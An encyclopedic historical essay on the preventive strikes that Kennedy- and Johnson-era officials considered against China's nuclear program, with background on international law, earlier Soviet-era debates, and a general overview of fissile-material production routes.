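# Preventive strikes considered and rejected against the Chinese, Pakistani and North Korean nuclear programs

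## Preventive strikes and the parts of a nuclear weapons program

American officials studied air strikes on China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964. From 1979 on, officials in Washington, New Delhi and Jerusalem planned attacks on Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, or newspapers reported that they had. In 1994, American officials studied air strikes on North Korea's Yongbyon complex. No government launched any of these strikes. China first tested a nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and all three have nuclear arsenals today.

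Each of these attacks would have been a preventive strike, an attack intended to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. People often use the term interchangeably with "preemptive strike," which is an attack on an enemy believed to be about to attack, usually within hours or days, in order to strike first. A government that strikes preventively faces no such deadline. It is usually the stronger side, and it acts because it expects its advantage to shrink.

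The UN Charter bans the use of force between states in Article 2(4), with two explicit exceptions: force that the Security Council authorizes, and self-defense "if an armed attack occurs" (Article 51). Lawyers disagree about whether that phrase ever allows a state to strike first. Strict readers hold that even an imminent attack is not enough. Others argue that an older customary right survived the Charter. They cite the standard that US Secretary of State Daniel Webster set in a dispute with Britain over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837: the need for self-defense must be instant and overwhelming, and must leave no choice of means. A study by Chatham House (2005), a London policy institute, notes that the International Court of Justice expressly left the question open in its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua's case against the United States. In December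 2004, a UN panel led by Anand Panyarachun, a former prime minister of Thailand, took the more permissive view that a state may act against an imminent attack (report reprinted in part by the ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross).

Preventive strikes have much weaker support. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter of an Oxford handbook on the use of force, arranges the kinds of early self-defense by the timing and certainty of the expected attack. They range from cases where a state must be virtually certain of the attack's time, place and author to preventive strikes, which require no such certainty and which advocates justify by the size of the danger and the difficulty of learning in time when it will turn into an attack. Almost any state could make that claim about an armed neighbor, and then Article 2(4) would forbid very little. A country with a half-built reactor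 cannot use a nuclear weapon for years, so bombing the reactor fails the test of imminence even on the permissive reading. The remaining legal route is a Security Council vote.

### Two routes to a bomb

The facilities an attacker would have to hit depend on how the rival makes its fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. For most states, making this material is the hardest part of a nuclear weapons program. The uranium and plutonium routes both start with uranium ore.

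Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to around 90 percent for a typical weapon. Chemists first turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. In a gaseous diffusion plant, compressors push this gas through a series of porous barriers. The molecules with uranium-235 are slightly lighter (349 atomic mass units against 352), so they move slightly faster and a few more of them get through. Each stage can multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most the square root of 352/349, or about 1.0043. Going from natural to 90 percent uranium means multiplying that ratio by roughly 1,260, which would take nearly 1,700 ideal stages. Real plants fall short of the ideal and use several thousand.

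A gas centrifuge also separates the isotopes, using a rotor that spins very fast and drives the heavier molecules toward the wall. The gain per stage is far larger. If each stage multiplies the ratio by 1.3, 28 stages in a row are enough. But one centrifuge handles very little gas, so each stage needs many machines side by side, and a plant with early models needs a few thousand to make one bomb's worth of uranium in a year.

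The plutonium route avoids enrichment by using a reactor that runs on natural uranium, in which some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Operators then remove the used fuel and let it cool, and a reprocessing plant dissolves it in acid and separates the plutonium chemically. North Korea took this route. In *North Korean Plutonium Production*, Albright (1994) judged that the small reactor at Yongbyon, with a heat output of 20 to 30 megawatts, could make enough plutonium for about one weapon a year.

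A nuclear weapon needs only a small amount of fissile material. Albright estimated that 6 to 13 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would make one or perhaps two weapons, and that about 25 kilograms would make four or five, which comes to roughly 5 or 6 kilograms each. Six kilograms of plutonium metal would fit inside a drinks can. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, uses a more cautious 8 kilograms of plutonium as its threshold for a first bomb, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

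Once a state has the material, its engineers still have to build a device that brings it together fast enough. Highly enriched uranium works in a simple gun design, which fires one piece of the metal into another, and the United States used such a weapon on Hiroshima without a full test beforehand. Plutonium needs implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a metal core from all sides at once. Developing an implosion device takes many trials with ordinary explosives, and a state will normally also want a full nuclear test.

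These steps make very different targets. The rebuilding times below are rough, and they assume that the engineers survive the attack.

| Step | Size and ease of finding | Time to rebuild | Radioactive hazard if bombed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and ore mills | Large, spread out, easy to find | Short, and stored ore can cover the gap | Low |
| Conversion to gas or reactor fuel | A medium-sized chemical works | One to a few years | Low, but the gas is poisonous |
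| Gaseous diffusion plant | Very large, easy to find | Many years | Low, but the gas is poisonous |
| Centrifuge plant | Fairly small, easy to hide | Months to a few years | Low, but the gas is poisonous |
| Plutonium-producing reactor | Medium-sized, hard to hide | Several years | Very low before fueling, high once it runs |
| Reprocessing plant | One long, thick-walled building | Several years | High once it has processed fuel |
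| Weapon assembly | A few workshops, easy to hide | Short | Limited, mainly plutonium dust |
| Test site | Visible while crews prepare a shot | Months | None before a test |

An air strike can do the most against enrichment plants and reactors, the middle rows of the table. Bombing uranium mines has little effect for years, and by the time a state is assembling weapons, its fissile material can be moved by truck. Bombing the test site delays the test but leaves the bomb intact. A strike therefore has to come after intelligence analysts have found the enrichment plant or reactor, and before enough material for a bomb has come out of it.

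That period is shorter still for a reactor. Bombing a reactor before it is fueled, as Israel did to Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, releases almost no radioactive material. After a reactor has run for some months, its core holds large amounts of intensely radioactive fission products, and a bomb that opens the core may spread them across the surrounding country and over the border. An attack on the reactor can also miss the plutonium, because operators move the used fuel to a cooling pond and then to a reprocessing plant, and store the separated plutonium in a vault somewhere. Bombing the empty reactor stops future production but does not destroy the plutonium already made.

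Intelligence does not always come in time, either. By Albright's account, US intelligence discovered the Yongbyon reactor in the early or mid-1980s, while the North Koreans were still building it, and it began operating in 1986. The reprocessing plant became publicly known only in 1989, when the press reported a large, narrow structure nearby. IAEA head Hans Blix visited the plant in 1992 and judged the building about 80 percent complete, with some 40 percent of its equipment in place. Its operators had already used it to separate plutonium, so a strike timed for the plant's completion would have come too late to prevent this.

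On the uranium route, the choice of enrichment technology matters most. A diffusion plant has thousands of stages, each with a compressor that runs day and night, so it needs enormous halls, heavy power lines and a great deal of cooling water. It uses tens of times as much electricity as centrifuges do for the same enrichment. These features are visible from space, and American analysts identified the Chinese plant at Lanzhou from satellite images. Centrifuges need only a modest power supply and fit underground or in an ordinary-looking factory, and a government can split them between several sites. The workshops that made them can also make more. Bombing Kahuta, where Pakistan ran its centrifuges, would have destroyed the machines there but left Pakistan with its drawings, spare rotors and trained staff elsewhere, and with any second hall that nobody had found.

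A state can also pursue enriched uranium and plutonium at the same time. In 1964, American analysts were watching Lanzhou for enriched uranium and Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, for plutonium. A strike on either site alone would have left the other operating.

### The debate over the Soviet Union, 1945–54

American officials first debated preventive attack with the Soviet Union as the target. In October 1945, the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a report on what the atomic bomb meant for postwar strategy. The historian Gian Gentile, who studied planning for preventive war between 1945 and 1950, found that the idea of striking an enemy who seemed to be preparing an atomic attack became widespread in those years. Because the idea went against the American ideal of never striking first, leaders were often cryptic when they argued for it, so the public record probably understates how many of them took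 it seriously. According to reviewers for H-Diplo/ISSF, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars believe.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and war broke out in Korea the following June. A few American officials then openly called for preventive war, which others had supported only in private. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews spoke on the theme "Aggressors for Peace" in Boston on 25 August 1950, at the 150th anniversary of the naval shipyard there. According to *What Are We Waiting For*, an account of the controversy, he reminded his audience that the American revolutionaries had started a war with Britain, and praised them for breaking the peace in a holy cause. The administration disowned the speech.

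Major General Orvil Anderson ran the Air War College in Alabama, where, Time reported, he privately lectured officers for three and four hours at a stretch on the case for an atomic attack on Russia. That summer he gave a local newspaper reporter the same opinion on the record. "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week," he said, as quoted in Time's *The Five Nests*. He added that he thought he could explain himself to Christ, since he would have saved civilization. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, suspended him and ordered an investigation. Anderson's "nests" were a short list of atomic plants, which makes his plan the closest forerunner of the strikes officials later considered on China, although the Soviet Union already had the bomb, unlike China when those strikes were considered.

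The US government had already examined preventive war in secret. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's long review of Cold War strategy from April 1950, considered war as one of four possible courses of action. It defined preventive war more broadly than later writers do, as any military attack not provoked by an attack on the United States or its allies. Supporters argued that the Soviet Union was in effect already at war with the free world, which might never mobilize properly except in a war. *NSC 68* called this "a powerful argument in the light of history" but rejected preventive war, partly because it would not work. The United States could attack at once only with atomic weapons, and it had 299 that year according to *China versus the United States*, a study of nuclear monopoly. *NSC 68* estimated that such an attack would not make Moscow surrender and that Soviet forces could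 still overrun most or all of Eurasia, including Western Europe.

Their other objections were moral and political. A surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and "morally corrosive", many people abroad would doubt that the war was just, and a decent international order would be hard to build afterward. The drafters rejected preventive war but allowed a preemptive counterattack against a blow already on its way "or about to be delivered".

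By 1954 the United States had 1,703 nuclear warheads, including hydrogen bombs, and the Soviet Union could do serious damage to American cities. At a news conference on 11 August, a reporter asked Eisenhower about continuing suggestions of preventive war, some of them from "people in high places" (Eisenhower 1954, *The President's News Conference*). He answered that the term could only mean a quick police action to avoid a cataclysm later, and that nuclear weapons had made this impossible. He said that a war that left several cities in ruins, with many thousands dead and injured, "isn't preventive war; that is war." When another reporter asked whether his objections were only military, he said there were all sorts of reasons against it, "moral and political and everything else", but that an idea so unthinkable needed no further argument.

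He had been slightly less categorical in private, saying during the 1953 policy review that he would prefer to drop a paragraph that flatly forbade aggressive military action against Soviet bloc territory. Historians still generally agree that he rejected preventive war, and planning papers from 1954 support them. The planning board of the National Security Council (1954) conceded in a December draft that the United States had no foreseeable way to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, short of an agreement or large-scale military action. It wrote that starting such action was unacceptable to the United States and its major allies, and that all of them must reject "the concept of preventive war or acts intended to provoke war". A bracketed passage added that if Soviet leaders concluded that Washington was bent on war, they might feel they had no choice but to start it themselves.

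A later National Security Council report extended this rule to China, ruling out preventive war to reduce "Soviet or Chinese Communist military power". Eisenhower's reasoning fitted the Chinese case less well, because he had in mind a war in which nuclear weapons destroyed whole cities, and China had no nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. If the Soviet Union stayed out, an attack on a few Chinese plants might have been much more like the quick police action he had thought impossible.

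## Kennedy looks for a way to stop the Chinese bomb, 1961–63

In January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over small islands in the Taiwan Strait, Mao Zedong ordered a full effort to build nuclear weapons. Soviet engineers helped at first, but the aid agreement began to break down in June 1959, and the Soviet Union never delivered the sample bomb it had promised. In December 1960, a month before John F. Kennedy became president, American intelligence analysts judged that China would most probably test its first weapon in 1963.

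Walt Rostow, one of Kennedy's advisers, recalled that the president expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s", according to Burr and Richelson (2000) in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, the fullest history of the episode. Kennedy's officials worried mainly about the effect on China's neighbors, and did not expect China to attack the United States with its first few bombs. In June 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that a nuclear China would be more "truculent and militant" and that other governments would feel pressure to come to terms with it, according to Burr (2014) in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, a collection of declassified documents. State Department officials thought that Asians would overrate Chinese power after a test, and that their governments might then loosen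 their ties with Washington. CIA analysts expected the rivals of any new nuclear power to want bombs of their own.

Officials first proposed remedies that did not involve force. In September 1961, George McGhee, who ran the State Department's Policy Planning Council, suggested encouraging India to test a nuclear device before China did, and perhaps helping it. Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused, writing that helping another country get the bomb "would start us down a jungle path from which I see no exit." A year later he approved a propaganda campaign, partly open and partly covert, to spread the idea that the Chinese program was behind schedule, so that people would react to the test by asking what had taken China so long.

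By January 1963 Kennedy wanted stronger measures against the Chinese nuclear program. On 10 January, less than three months after the Cuban missile crisis ended, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told CIA director John McCone that Cuba and the Chinese program were the two issues foremost in the president's mind. Bundy explained that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly that "it would be intolerable", and that the United States should be ready to take "some form of action" unless the Chinese agreed to stop. McCone admitted that the CIA knew very little for certain about how far the program had progressed.

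Kennedy told the National Security Council much the same on 22 January. American, British and Soviet diplomats were then negotiating a nuclear test ban treaty, and Kennedy said its primary purpose was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. He expected the Chinese to be the main antagonists of the United States from the late 1960s on. But China was not part of the negotiations and did not want to sign, so a ban could stop its program only if somebody enforced it.

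W. Averell Harriman, who had been ambassador in Moscow during the Second World War, wrote to Kennedy the next day suggesting a way to do that. Soviet leaders dreaded a nuclear-armed West Germany, and so did Harriman. If Washington and Moscow reached an understanding about both Germany and China, he wrote, "together we could compel China to stop nuclear development", by threatening to destroy the facilities if necessary. Much of what Kennedy tried over the next six months followed from this letter.

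### The Joint Chiefs' options

In February, Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, asked the Joint Chiefs how the United States might use "persuasion, pressure, or coercion" to make China sign a test ban. The Chiefs replied on 29 April, with General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, acting as chairman.

The mildest options in their report were diplomatic and propaganda campaigns, along with inducements such as trade, food aid and membership in international organizations. The chiefs then listed ways to use force. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, who had ruled Taiwan since losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, could infiltrate the mainland, sabotage facilities or invade. The US Navy could blockade the coast. South Korea could invade North Korea to put pressure on China's border, which would have restarted a war that had stopped only ten years earlier. American aircraft could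 bomb the nuclear plants with conventional weapons. The last option was to use a tactical nuclear weapon on a selected Chinese target.

LeMay, who had directed the firebombing of Japanese cities in 1945, called it "unrealistic to use overt military force" against China in his cover memo. He argued that a government that signed a treaty under duress might not keep it. If the United States acted alone, it would have to expect retaliation and escalation, and it would struggle to justify the attack abroad. The chiefs were confident that American aircraft could destroy the plants analysts had identified, with either conventional or nuclear bombs. But they thought that China might respond by attacking American allies in Asia, and that defeating such an attack would probably take tactical nuclear weapons.

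LeMay's point about duress applies only to Nitze's aim of getting a Chinese signature, which China could later go back on. A raid to wreck the enrichment plant at Lanzhou would have set China back whatever its leaders promised afterward. The argument about retaliation applies equally to both aims, and it is the one officials kept returning to.

The chiefs thought Soviet help could change this. LeMay wrote that Soviet participation in air strikes, or at least approval of them, could "well be the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence". China and the Soviet Union had been formal allies since 1950, and the chiefs expected Soviet forces to intervene on China's side if the United States attacked without Moscow's consent. With that consent, Chinese leaders would face both superpowers alone. The chiefs doubted they would get it. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*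 (Burr and Richelson 2001) points out that they also overrated Moscow's remaining influence in Beijing, because they had not grasped how deep the quarrel between the two communist governments ran.

### The price of Soviet help

McGeorge Bundy may have been the first senior American official to raise the Chinese program directly with the Soviets. Over lunch on 17 May, he proposed a "private and serious exchange of views" about it to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Dobrynin answered by complaining about an American plan for Europe called the multilateral force.

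Under this plan, NATO would control a fleet of ships armed with medium-range ballistic missiles and manned by crews from several member countries. American officials had proposed it because some allies, especially West Germany, disliked depending on nuclear weapons that only the United States controlled. Washington hoped that giving these allies a part in decisions about nuclear use would keep West Germans from wanting their own bomb. Soviet leaders thought the fleet would instead bring West Germany closer to one. Germany had invaded their country in 1941, and they feared any such step, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of agreements between the two superpowers.

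Dobrynin told Bundy that the fleet made it no easier for his government to deal with Chinese nuclear ambitions. Soviet leaders would have found it awkward to tell China that it must not have nuclear weapons while West German sailors were learning to handle NATO's. Bundy replied that the fleet was in Moscow's interest because it would tie West Germany more closely to NATO. Dobrynin would not discuss China any further.

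On 10 June, Kennedy announced that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed to receive a senior American envoy to discuss the test ban, and he chose Harriman for the job. Arthur Barber, one of Nitze's assistants, thought Harriman should also propose an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and wrote a paper for the briefing book called *Aborting the ChiCom Nuclear Capability*. ("ChiCom" was official shorthand for Chinese Communist.) Barber laid out a sequence of moves that Washington and Moscow would agree on beforehand. Moscow would start by trying to persuade the Chinese, and if everything else failed, American and Soviet aircraft would jointly bomb a "minimum complex" of installations.

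Barber assumed that Washington and Moscow already wanted to eliminate the Chinese program and were ready to work together on it. Harriman had yet to find out whether this was true, so the paper could not help anyone judge whether the scheme was realistic. Barber did see that the multilateral force was the main obstacle, and he believed the Soviet Union would never support such measures unless Washington dropped it or changed it substantially.

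At a White House meeting on 21 June, Kennedy asked how Harriman should handle the subject of China in Moscow. William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, answered that if the Americans could get together with the Soviets, they could handle the Chinese, "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities." Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded the remark in his diary. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) recounts that the government cut the remark when it published the diary entry in its official history, and released it only after a later request. Such an accident would have been hard to stage, because Lanzhou and Baotou lie too far inland for a bomber to plausibly reach them by mistake.

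Kennedy was at least willing to discuss the concession the Soviets wanted. When Foster mentioned joint action against China at a cabinet meeting a few weeks before the mission, the president raised the possibility of "giving up the MLF concept" (the multilateral force) as part of a nonproliferation agreement. Bundy saw the force as something to bargain with. Rusk objected that the allies were already too deeply involved in the plan, and Kennedy did not press the point. Harriman therefore went to Moscow without the concession that Dobrynin had asked about and Barber had thought essential.

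Harriman arrived on 14 July, and the next day Kennedy sent him instructions on China. He was to stress to Khrushchev that even a small Chinese nuclear force "could be very dangerous to us all." He was also to find out what Khrushchev thought about "limiting or preventing Chinese nuclear development", and whether he would "take Soviet action" or "accept U.S. action aimed in this direction."

The main negotiation went quickly. Khrushchev refused to allow inspections on Soviet territory, and according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his meeting with Harriman on 15 July, the American and British envoys then agreed to work on a treaty that did not require any. On 25 July the negotiators initialed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all but underground tests. Another *Editorial Note* records that Khrushchev told Harriman the next day that Kennedy's speech of 10 June was the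 best by any president since Roosevelt.

Khrushchev's good mood did not extend to China. In a *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman reported that Khrushchev and his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had several times brushed aside an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, which Harriman had been using to "hammer away at China". He proposed to play the agreement down from then on, because if he pursued it the Soviets would probably bring up the multilateral force and American nuclear weapons in Europe, and he would have to retreat.

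When Harriman raised the Chinese program itself, Khrushchev said that he could not agree to isolate Beijing as long as France also refused to join the test ban. He made light of his dispute with the Chinese leaders and denied that a nuclear China could threaten the Soviet Union. He expected the bomb to make the Chinese "more restrained", since in his experience the one who lacked nuclear weapons "was the one who shouted the loudest."

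Khrushchev was probably hiding some of what he thought. In a memorandum to Rusk on 11 September, *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (Hughes 1963), the head of State Department intelligence judged from the Soviet and Chinese quarrel over the treaty that Soviet leaders clearly opposed a Chinese bomb. But they could not necessarily plot with Washington to stop it. A Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping had recently broken off bitter ideological talks in Moscow, possibly because Harriman was there. Burr and Richelson argue that Khrushchev could not have survived politically if he had discussed joint action against a fellow socialist country, and that any leak would have damaged Soviet authority among communists everywhere.

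Nothing in Khrushchev's answer to Harriman in July 1963 suggests that giving up the multilateral force would have been enough. Dobrynin had named the force as the obstacle in May, and it stood in the way of an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but the reasons Khrushchev gave were about France and China itself. American and Soviet diplomats settled the question of nuclear weapons in NATO between 1964 and 1966, on terms that denied West Germany an independent nuclear force. That settlement helped produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but China had tested a bomb before they reached it.

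After the Moscow talks, American officials kept seeking a milder form of Soviet help. At the United Nations that autumn, Rusk and Gromyko discussed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Gromyko again objected to the multilateral force, and Rusk retorted that the Soviet Union "had lost its virginity" when it helped the Chinese program. On 10 October, Gromyko told Kennedy that an agreement would make China's position "more difficult and delicate". No Soviet official came closer than this to offering pressure on China, let alone support for air strikes.

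### Commandos from Taiwan

Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan was much keener. Chiang still hoped to reconquer the mainland, and a Chinese bomb would have ended that hope. In September 1963 his son Chiang Ching-kuo, a general who ran the island's security services, came to Washington. The State Department publicly claimed to have invited him, but the invitation had come from McCone.

On 10 September, Chiang discussed airborne raids on China's nuclear facilities at CIA headquarters. He then met McGeorge Bundy and asked for "transportation and technical assistance" so that his commandos could carry out a raid. Bundy had no interest in helping the Nationalists seize territory, because an invasion might start a major war or push Beijing and Moscow back together. But he said the United States was very interested in whether something could be planned to delay the nuclear program, though any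 such measure needed "most careful study".

Chiang saw Kennedy the next day. The president asked "whether it would be possible to send 300 to 500 men by air" to places as distant as Baotou, and whether the Chinese would probably shoot the planes down. Baotou is about 2,000 kilometers from Taiwan, and transport aircraft would have had to fly most of that distance over defended territory. Chiang answered that CIA officials had told him the day before that the operation was feasible.

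Kennedy had heard similar assurances before the Bay of Pigs landing in April 1961, three months after he took office. Fidel Castro's forces defeated the CIA-trained Cuban exiles within three days. Kennedy told Chiang that he did not want another operation "based more on hope than on realistic appraisals." He asked for better intelligence about conditions on the mainland so that any action they took would fit the situation.

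Kennedy did not rule out the raid. A few days later, McCone and Chiang agreed to set up a joint group to study whether Nationalist teams could attack the nuclear sites. Any operation would need approval from the top leaders of both governments. The group's conclusions are unknown. The CIA kept studying the use of sabotage teams until at least early 1964.

That autumn, under American direction, a pilot from Taiwan also tried to fly a U-2 spy plane with an infrared camera over Baotou. The flight failed. Analysts wrongly believed the site held a plutonium reactor, and the camera was meant to show whether it was hot. Burr and Richelson write that a hot reactor would have been off limits to attack, presumably because bombing it would have released radioactive material. The flight is among the better signs that someone in Washington was thinking about an attack in practical terms.

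Some of this was reaching the press. Stewart Alsop, a columnist with access to the president and his advisers, wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that Kennedy and his inner circle had agreed in principle to use whatever means were necessary to keep China from becoming a nuclear power. He thought this would be technically easy, requiring only a "few rather small bangs."

### The air plan

On 31 July, four days after Harriman reported Khrushchev's refusal, William Bundy, a Pentagon official and McGeorge Bundy's older brother, secretly asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack China's nuclear production plants with conventional weapons and cause the most severe damage and delay possible. The next day Kennedy told a press conference that China presented a "menacing situation" and that he would like to take "some steps now" to make it less likely that China would become a full nuclear power.

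The planning was slow. On 4 November 1963 General Maxwell Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that he was not satisfied with the staff's air plan. On 18 November, four days before Kennedy's death, Taylor sent his colleagues a paper about how to "prevent or delay" the Chinese program, for discussion under the title "Unconventional Warfare Program BRAVO". The title suggests raids or sabotage.

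The work continued under Lyndon Johnson. On 13 December William Bundy, who now doubted that anything was "really feasible", proposed passing the question to the National Security Council's committee on covert operations, and the deputy secretary of defense asked McCone to look into it. The next day the chiefs reported that a conventional attack could work but would take many sorties (missions flown by a single aircraft). They recommended also studying an attack on the same plants with tactical nuclear weapons.

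Aircrews in 1963 dropped unguided bombs, most of which missed. If, for illustration, each sortie had a 10 percent chance of wrecking a given building, it would take 22 sorties to bring the chance that all of them failed below 10 percent (0.9^22 ≈ 0.098). A group of sites with ten such buildings would need about 220 sorties, plus fighter escorts, tankers and aircraft to attack air defenses. A single nuclear bomb could destroy a whole site. Burr and Richelson think the number of sorties was probably what led the chiefs to suggest nuclear weapons, and they have no doubt that civilian officials ignored the suggestion. A nuclear strike to stop the Chinese bomb would have lost the United States far more support in Asia than a Chinese test could.

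The plan showed that American aircraft could destroy the plants, but not secretly. Foster later remembered Kennedy musing about "an anonymous airplane" that would fly over and take out the Chinese facilities. The United States might conceivably have been able to deny sending one aircraft, but hundreds of sorties over several days would have needed American bases, probably on the territory of Asian allies, and Chinese and Soviet commanders could easily have taken them for the start of a general war.

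### Talk or intent

McGeorge Bundy later played this down. In *Danger and Survival*, his 1988 history of decisions about the bomb, he wrote that the White House discussions of preventive action against China had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent." That same year, an article by the historian Gordon Chang first documented in public how Kennedy and his advisers had considered force. Chang portrayed Kennedy as militant on the question, and Burr and Richelson, working from papers declassified in the 1990s, agreed. They also found that Bundy himself had been the central figure, passing Kennedy's instructions to the CIA, sounding out Dobrynin and encouraging Chiang Ching-kuo.

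Bundy was wrong about the planning, which went beyond conversations. In April the Joint Chiefs wrote a report on coercing China, and by December they had written an air plan. McCone set up a planning group with Taiwan, and someone judged an infrared flight over Baotou worth the risk to a pilot. The Pentagon draws up plans for many wars that no president means to fight, but Nitze asked for the April report within weeks of Kennedy telling the National Security Council that stopping China was the main purpose of the test ban. He is unlikely to have done so without approval from above.

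Kennedy's intent is harder to establish. The most direct evidence is an August 1964 interview, secret until 1994, in which Foster recalled that Kennedy had been ready to sacrifice the multilateral force to get Soviet help in taking action, "if necessary physically, against China." Foster was there, and he gave the interview less than a year after Kennedy's death. But he had also suggested the accidental drop, so he may have read his own enthusiasm into Kennedy's remarks, which he described as thinking out loud.

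The message to Harriman is better evidence, because it was an instruction. Chang, and Burr and Richelson after him, read the "action" in it as political pressure and, if that failed, military attack. The historian Lawrence Freedman argues that Kennedy had no specific idea in mind and was not really pressing for a strike. The word is vague enough for either reading. Still, Kennedy asked whether Khrushchev would "accept" American action, and he would not have needed Soviet acceptance for a diplomatic note or a propaganda campaign. He was probably asking about something the Soviet Union might otherwise resist, such as a blockade or bombing.

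Kennedy's reactions to plans that required concessions or risks strengthen Freedman's case. He let Rusk talk him out of trading away the multilateral force, although he had called a nuclear China intolerable. He met Chiang's commando proposal with skeptical questions. In nearly every version of an attack that he is known to have considered, the Soviet Union or Taiwan would do the bombing or take the blame, or the aircraft would be unmarked. He seems to have badly wanted the Chinese program gone but not to have decided to start a war over it. Burr and Richelson themselves write that nobody will ever know whether he would have pushed for an attack. When he died, three weeks before the Joint Chiefs finished their plan, he had not yet seen a careful study of what a nuclear China would do or of the likely consequences of a strike.

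## The decision to let China test, 1964

Five weeks before Kennedy died, Robert Johnson, the East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, finished a careful study of what a nuclear China would do. He had a draft of more than 200 pages by June 1963, a month before Harriman sounded out Khrushchev in Moscow. He then worked with officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies on a version half as long, and Burr and Richelson report that the group broadly agreed with it. Some of Kennedy's advisers considered showing it to him, but he probably never saw it.

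### What a Chinese bomb would change

Kennedy had called a nuclear China intolerable. Robert Johnson (1963), in *A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability*, came close to the opposite view, arguing that for the indefinite future Chinese nuclear weapons would not "alter the real relations of power among the major states" or the military balance in Asia. China was already the strongest military power in the region, but American forces held it in check and would still do so if it had a few bombs.

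His main argument was that American nuclear forces could reach China, while Chinese forces would be unable to reach the United States for many years. He expected China to start with about fifteen propeller-driven bombers and possibly two jets, and thought it unlikely to deploy missiles before 1967. In a nuclear war, China could do significant damage to American bases in Asia, but the United States could destroy China as a functioning state. He therefore thought Chinese leaders very unlikely to use a nuclear weapon first unless the mainland came under serious attack. Having the bomb might even make them more cautious, because bombers parked on open airfields are easy to destroy, and Chinese leaders would have to assume that a major act of aggression might lead the United States to attack the bombers.

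Some officials thought a Chinese bomb would limit what the United States could do in a war in Asia. Until then, the United States could threaten to use nuclear weapons there without fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation, which gave it some control over how far a war would escalate. Once China had a few bombs, an amphibious landing would look much riskier, because it crowds troops and ships into a small area. Robert Johnson answered that China could not bomb a landing without provoking a nuclear attack on itself. He also thought these officials overestimated what the United States stood to lose, since using nuclear weapons in Asia would already do so much political damage that the threat was not very believable. He wrote that the real loss would be the freedom to attack the mainland with nuclear weapons, in some circumstances, with little risk of nuclear retaliation.

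Chinese leaders wanted the bomb largely to stop other countries from threatening China. Burr quotes Mao telling the Politburo in 1956 that "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing".

Robert Johnson expected Chinese leaders to use the bomb to frighten their neighbors, to press for the removal of American bases and to test American commitments with small military probes. He also judged that India, Japan and Australia could each probably build a nuclear device by 1969 or 1970 if they decided to soon, though he saw a significant chance of that only in India. He advised Washington to reassure Asian governments, keep enough conventional forces at hand to answer a probe quickly, and react quietly to the test, because a loud reaction would persuade people that the test mattered more than it did.

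Rusk reviewed the study in mid-October and liked it. A few weeks later, an interagency group under Walt Rostow, who now ran the Policy Planning Council, discussed the study and how to "strangle the baby in the cradle" before China tested. Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff told McGeorge Bundy that if China was going to stay cautious, "there would be less incentive for us" to attack.

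Other analysts disagreed about the danger of a nuclear China. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, which worked for the Air Force, and the State Department's intelligence bureau also expected China to stay cautious. But in 1962 an Air Force general, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses under a Pentagon contract, had warned that China might misjudge its strength and escalate a conflict to nuclear war. Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the State Department argued that a modest Chinese nuclear force might serve American interests, because it could threaten the Soviet Union without reaching the United States. Burr and Richelson could not establish whether this idea influenced senior officials.

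### Four ways to attack

No civilian official had yet examined an attack in detail. Rostow promised Rusk that his staff would, and gave the job to Robert Johnson. Johnson finished in April 1964, after going over his draft with the CIA and the Pentagon. In *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (Johnson 1964), he ruled out at the start any attack that was "simply a power play", whether by the United States alone or with the Soviet Union, because it would do too much political damage. Washington would need a justification, such as Chinese aggression or a breach of arms control agreements, or would have to hide its part in the attack.

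He considered four methods of attack. The most direct was an open American air raid with conventional bombs. He assumed such a raid could put the known plants out of action, but it would probably take a relatively heavy attack to force the Chinese to start again from scratch.

If Taiwan's air force bombed the plants, everyone would conclude that the United States was behind the raid, because Taiwan had no significant bomber force. A ground attack by agents already inside China was not possible because no such agents were available.

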